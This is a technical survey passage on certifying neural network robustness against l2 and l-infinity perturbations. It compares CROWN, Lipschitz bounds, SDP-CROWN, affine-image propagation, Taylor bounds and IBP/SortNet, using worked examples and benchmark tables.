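Shi and colleagues write out the steps. Near the output, the score is a weighted sum of ReLU outputs. To bound it from below, replace each ReLU with its lower line if its weight is positive and with its upper line if its weight is negative. This leaves a weighted sum of pre-activations, which is also a weighted sum of the previous layer's ReLU outputs, so the same step applies again. At the input, a linear function w·x + b remains. Its minimum over the l_p ball of radius ε around x₀ is

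w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖_q,

where l_q is the dual norm. Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019), in *Fastened CROWN*, give this closed form for every l_p norm.

In linear bound propagation, the lines that bound each activation function depend on pre-activation bounds, which come from running the same procedure from each hidden layer in turn. For H hidden layers of n neurons, this takes about H²/2 products of n-by-n matrices for every input. Each calculation also covers only one radius, so finding the largest certifiable radius requires repeating it in a binary search. A global Lipschitz bound is computed once per network. Each input then requires only one forward pass and a division, which gives the radius directly.

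Lyu and colleagues also prove that a linear programming solver cannot improve on CROWN if it uses the same two lines for each neuron throughout, so any improvement has to come from better lines.

### The example network, where linear bounds win

At x = 1.5, the product bound certifies a radius of 0.167, LipSDP 0.25, and the exact constant 0.5, whether global or local. For inputs within 0.75, x runs from 0.75 to 2.25. The first neuron is always on, and CROWN bounds the other two by

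x − 1 ≤ ReLU(x − 1) ≤ (5/6)(x − 0.75),

0 ≤ ReLU(x − 2) ≤ (1/6)(x − 0.75).

The second neuron has a negative output weight, so the lower bound on f uses its upper line:

f(x) ≥ x − (5/6)(x − 0.75) + 0 = x/6 + 0.625.

The minimum is 0.75, at the left end of the region. The opposite choice of lines gives f(x) ≤ x/6 + 0.875, with a maximum of 1.25 at the right end. Both values are exact, since f(0.75) = 0.75 and f(2.25) = 1.25. For any radius r between 0.5 and 1, the same calculation gives a minimum of 1.5 − r. This is above the threshold of 0.5 for every radius below 1, the true distance to the boundary.

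The linear bounds succeed because they still depend on x, so most of the increase in the first neuron cancels against the second. Interval arithmetic loses this cancellation because it bounds each neuron by constants. At radius 0.75 it gives f(x) ≥ 0.75 − 1.25 + 0 = −0.5, and it certifies only radii below 0.25.

The choice of lower line can matter as much. At x = 3, the score is 2 and the boundary is 2.5 away. CROWN's usual rule gives an unstable neuron a lower line of slope 1 if the neuron's upper limit exceeds the absolute value of its lower limit, and slope 0 otherwise. For the third neuron, this rule gives the line x − 2, and the certified radius is 1.5, the same as the exact Lipschitz constant gives. The verifier α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to search for the best slope between 0 and 1. With slope 0, it certifies every radius below 2.5.

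### A sum of 100 ReLUs, where the Lipschitz bound wins

The product bound is exact for ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(x₁₀₀) over the l2 ball of radius 1 around zero. The first weight matrix is the identity, with norm 1, and the second is a row of 100 ones, with norm 10, so the product bound is 10. The sum is 0 at the center of the ball, so it cannot exceed 10 within the ball, and it reaches 10 when every input is 0.1.

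Each input can range from −1 to 1 on its own, so the tightest upper line for each ReLU is (x_i + 1)/2. Adding the lines gives 50 + (x₁ + … + x₁₀₀)/2. The second term is at most 5 in the ball, so the linear bound is 55. If the prediction flips when the sum of the ReLUs exceeds 10, the Lipschitz certificate covers every perturbation smaller than 1, while the linear certificate covers only those smaller than 10/55, or about 0.18.

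The offset of 50 causes the error. A line valid for each x_i between −1 and 1 has to hold on the whole box, including the corner where all 100 inputs equal 1. That corner is at distance 10 from the centre, ten times the radius of the ball. Over an l-infinity ball of radius 1, the region is this box, and the linear bound of 100 is exact.

Splitting the problem into cases by neuron state helps very little here. Fixing the states of ten neurons creates 1,024 cases, and the worst of them still has a bound of 50.7.

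### SDP-CROWN

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, put the ball back into linear bound propagation. Suppose the pre-activations z of a layer lie within l2 distance ρ of a centre ẑ, and we want a line g·z + h that stays below c·ReLU(z). For any positive λ, the expression λ(‖z − ẑ‖² − ρ²)/2 is never positive inside the ball. Adding it to c·ReLU(z) − g·z can only lower the value there, so the minimum of the sum over all z is a valid h. This minimum splits into a separate problem for each neuron, which is quadratic on either side of zero, and the result is

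h = −½ · ( λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + Σ φ_i²/λ ),

φ_i = min(c_i − g_i − λẑ_i, g_i + λẑ_i, 0).

Chiu and colleagues derive the formula from a semidefinite relaxation, but using it requires no SDP solver. The formula adds one parameter per layer, λ, which gradient ascent can tune along with the slopes.

Bounding the sum of 100 ReLUs from above is equivalent to bounding its negative from below, so every c_i is −1. Keeping the old slopes, g_i = −½, gives h = −½(λ + 25/λ), which has a maximum of −5 at λ = 5. This reduces the offset from 50 to 5 and the bound from 55 to exactly 10. Chiu and colleagues prove that for a ball centred at zero, the offset can shrink by a factor of up to √n, which is 10 here.

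SDP-CROWN also needs a ball at deeper layers. On networks with small Lipschitz bounds, it computes the ball's radius by multiplying the input radius by the spectral norms of the preceding layers, so it uses a product bound.

The 2025 experiments used networks that Chiu and colleagues had retrained to have small product bounds. The table shows the share of 200 test images that each method certified. Times for the two Lipschitz methods, which bound the network once, are totals. Times for the other methods are averages per image. The fifth column gives the best result from β-CROWN, which adds branching, and GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, which also add cutting planes.

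| Network, l2 radius | Product bound | LipSDP | α-CROWN | Best with branching | SDP-CROWN | Not broken by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | 29% (0.02 s) | 30.5% (62 s) | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 41% (173 s) | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 54% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall, 0.3 | 77.5% (0.1 s) | 78.5% (0.9 h) | 0% (17 s) | 19.5% (248 s) | 81.5% (12 s) | 84.5% |
| MNIST, ConvLarge, 0.3 | 77% (1 s) | no result | 0% (66 s) | 0% (304 s) | 79.5% (88 s) | 84% |
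| CIFAR-10, CNN-A, 24/255 | 39% (0.2 s) | 39% (1.7 h) | 7.5% (3.8 s) | 20% (201 s) | 49% (12 s) | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B, 24/255 | 33% (0.3 s) | no result | 0% (8.7 s) | 3% (193 s) | 49.5% (16 s) | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C, 24/255 | 36.5% (0.2 s) | 38.5% (1 h) | 24.5% (5.8 s) | 36% (101 s) | 42.5% (10 s) | 47% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall, 24/255 | 33% (0.2 s) | 33.5% (1.2 h) | 6% (4.4 s) | 18% (220 s) | 43.5% (9 s) | 52.5% |
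| CIFAR-10, ConvDeep, 24/255 | 39.5% (0.3 s) | 39.5% (1.9 h) | 22.5% (9.2 s) | 31.5% (133 s) | 46% (25 s) | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge, 8/255 | 47.5% (1.2 s) | no result | 2.5% (47 s) | 6% (282 s) | 63.5% (73 s) | 72.5% |

The product bound certifies more inputs than the branching verifiers on eight of the nine networks, and takes about a second or less. LipSDP certifies at most two percentage points more than the product bound, probably because training had already reduced the product bound and left little room for a tighter global bound to improve on it. SDP-CROWN certifies more inputs than both Lipschitz methods on all nine networks, so even on these networks a single global Lipschitz bound underestimates the true robust radius.

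The exception is the small fully connected network, where branching certifies 41% and SDP-CROWN certifies 32.5%. A full semidefinite relaxation reached 53% there, one point below the upper bound set by the attack, but it took 0.3 hours per image and was too slow for the other eight networks.

At 73 seconds per image, SDP-CROWN would need about eight days to process the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on the graphics processor used. Running faster checks first would save most of that time. On ConvLarge, the product bound certifies 47.5% of the images, and another 27.5% are either misclassified or successfully attacked, so a quarter need the slower method.

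### Keeping the tilted ellipsoid

SDP-CROWN does much worse on networks without small Lipschitz bounds. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace this to two kinds of looseness. A method can enclose a layer's pre-activations in too large a region, and it can then choose a poor linear bound over that region.

A weight matrix maps a ball to an ellipsoid that is usually tilted and may be very narrow in some directions. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) has singular values 1.9 and 0.1, so it maps the unit disc to an ellipse 19 times as long as it is wide. The two pre-activations are always nearly equal on this ellipse, and ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) is at most about 0.14. In the smallest axis-aligned box around the ellipse, the difference can reach 1.35. SDP-CROWN also encloses the ellipse in an axis-aligned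 ellipsoid, but here that is a disc of radius 1.9, which doesn't lower the bound.

The new method keeps the tilted ellipsoid as an extra constraint, which is exact at the first layer. Using this constraint requires an upper bound on the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the weights and one multiplier per neuron. SDP-CROWN uses the squared spectral norm of the weights times the largest multiplier, which ignores direction. A full SDP would be exact but far too slow. Chiu and colleagues instead use Gershgorin's theorem, as ECLipsE-GC does, and optimize the scaling of the row sums. In a convolution, two inputs interact only if some kernel window contains both, so most entries of the matrix are zero and the program never stores it in full. The method also optimizes the slopes g freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN.

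They tested it on five networks trained without any limit on the Lipschitz constant. "Ordinary" and "adversarial" refer to the type of training, and times are again averages per image.

| Network, l2 radius | Product bound | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | New method | New method with branching | Not broken by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary, 0.15 | 0% | 30.5% (112 s) | 42% (8 s) | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) | 98% |
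| MNIST, adversarial, 0.25 | 0% | 3.5% (147 s) | 33% (8 s) | 90.5% (4 s) | 96.5% (7 s) | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 8/255 | 0% | 25% (104 s) | 34.5% (7 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 0% | 13.5% (123 s) | 9% (8 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 0% | 13.5% (116 s) | 14.5% (7 s) | 37.5% (21 s) | 42% (43 s) | 53% |

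The product bound certifies none of the images here, even though the attack finds only between 2% and 47% of them misclassified or vulnerable. On all nine networks from the 2025 table, the new method with branching comes within two percentage points of the limit set by the attack, so verification at these radii is nearly solved for those networks.

### Adding derivatives to a Lipschitz certificate

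Another hybrid starts from the Lipschitz side. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, treat the ordinary certificate as the lowest of three levels. For a smooth function f and an l2 ball of radius ε around x₀, the three upper bounds on the increase in f are

- L · ε
- ‖∇f(x₀)‖ · ε + ½ · L₁ · ε²
- ‖∇f(x₀)‖ · ε + ½ · λ · ε² + ⅙ · L₂ · ε³

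L₁ is a Lipschitz bound for the gradient, and L₂ is a Lipschitz bound for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. λ is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue at x₀, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. The higher levels use the slope at the input and limit only how quickly it can grow.

The function tanh(x) has Lipschitz constant L = 1, and its first and second derivatives have Lipschitz constants L₁ ≈ 0.77 and L₂ = 2. At x = 2 its slope is 0.07. If x changes by up to 0.5, the bounds on the fall in tanh(x) based on L, L₁ and L₂ are 0.5, 0.13 and 0.094, and the true value is 0.059. At radius 2 they are 2, 1.68 and 3.08, so the L₂ bound is now the loosest. The L₂ bound is tighter than the L₁ bound up to a radius of 0.95, and the L₁ bound is tighter than the L bound up to 2.41. All three are valid, so the program takes the smallest.

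Entesari and Fazlyab compute L₂ with a layer-by-layer recursion, which they believe is the first practical one. It requires activations with two continuous derivatives, which excludes ReLU. They tested the bounds on a drone controller with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons, splitting the input region until the bounds were accurate enough. At a tolerance of 0.01, the second-order bound cut the number of pieces from 908,000 to 120,000 and the time from 320 to 109 seconds. At 0.001, it cut the pieces from 1.6 million to 435,000 but the time only from 555 to 531 seconds, because the Hessian calculation made each piece take about three times as long. They compared the method only with the first-order bound, not with linear bound propagation.

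For l-infinity perturbations of size ε, the term with λ grows by a factor of n and the cubic term by a factor of n^1.5. This growth is tolerable with six inputs, but with 3,072 it would probably cancel the benefit at most useful radii.

### When training can choose the network

The comparison changes again if a network can be trained for each method. For l2 perturbations, 1-Lipschitz networks are well ahead on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt certifies 73.2% of test images at a radius of 36/255. In tests by Chiu and colleagues in 2026, their affine-image method with branching got its best CIFAR-10 result on ConvLarge, certifying 70.5% at a radius 4.5 times smaller. A better verifier could not close this gap, because ConvLarge's accuracy under attack is only 72.5% at the smaller radius. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, Hu and colleagues list certified accuracies of 29.0%, 19.0% and 12.1%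 for BRONet, a Lipschitz network from 2025, at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255.

For l-infinity perturbations, the usual alternative is interval bound propagation (IBP), which trains a network so that plain interval arithmetic can certify it. A linear layer maps an interval with centre μ and half-width r to one with centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) applies this to the differences between logits, which the pairwise Lipschitz certificate also uses.

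IBP's bound is never looser than the one given by the product of the layers' l-infinity norms. If no entry can move by more than r from its value at x₀, then after a linear layer none can move by more than the layer's norm times r, and a ReLU cannot enlarge the movement. On the example network, this product is 3 and certifies a radius of 0.167, while IBP certifies 0.25. A product of spectral norms can still give a tighter bound than IBP in deep networks. Converting it to l-infinity loosens it by a factor of √n only once, whereas IBP's half-widths can grow by a factor of √n at every layer if the weight matrices are orthogonal with entries all ±1/√n.

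SortNet uses distance neurons to avoid the weakness of ordinary l-infinity layers. Zhang and colleagues compared SortNet with IBP and related methods on CIFAR-10 in 2022. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, except in the last column, which shows the time to certify the whole test set.

| Method | l-infinity radius 2/255 | l-infinity radius 8/255 | Certification time |
|---|---|---|---|
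| IBP, improved training | 66.8%, 52.9% | 48.9%, 35.0% | 4 s |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.5%, 54.0% | 46.0%, 33.1% | 7 s |
| SortNet, better of two versions | 67.7%, 56.9% | 54.8%, 40.4% | 8 s |
| COLT, with a mixed-integer solver | 78.4%, 60.5% | 51.7%, 27.5% | about 28 h |

At the smaller radius, COLT has the best clean and certified accuracy, but it needs a solver that takes more than a day. SortNet leads at the larger radius. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, certified accuracy was 93.4% for SortNet, 93.1% for the best IBP network, and 2.0% for a MaxMin network with ordinary linear layers. So in l-infinity, the type of Lipschitz network matters far more than the choice between SortNet and IBP.

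Training methods have advanced since 2022. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods, so SortNet's lead may no longer hold.

### Which method to use

For an ordinary network and l-infinity perturbations, linear bound propagation with branching is the natural first choice. It handles box-shaped input regions, which is the shape of an l-infinity ball, whereas the Lipschitz bound obtained by multiplying layer norms is usually far too large for such a network. A local Jacobian bound is worth computing only if the slope matters, for example to prove that an output increases with an input.

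For l2 perturbations of an ordinary network, a global Lipschitz bound is again useless, and the standard linear verifiers are useful only at small radii. The affine-image version of SDP-CROWN is the best option in these results, but its tests cover only five such networks, all fairly small, and take up to 49 seconds per image.

If a network has a small product bound, the Lipschitz check should come first, because it certifies many inputs with only a forward pass each. SDP-CROWN or its successor can handle the remaining inputs. For a single input, the amount of computation hardly matters. Both certificates are sound, so one can compute both and keep the larger radius.

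A verifier that takes seconds per image is too slow for a stream of live inputs. Against l2 perturbations, a 1-Lipschitz network gives the highest certified accuracy here and takes the least computation to check. In l-infinity, both SortNet and IBP certify thousands of images in seconds, so the choice depends on the radius and clean accuracy the application needs. If the certificate must also cover 32-bit rounding, Murray's results favour the Lipschitz check, at least for networks trained to keep their layer norms small.
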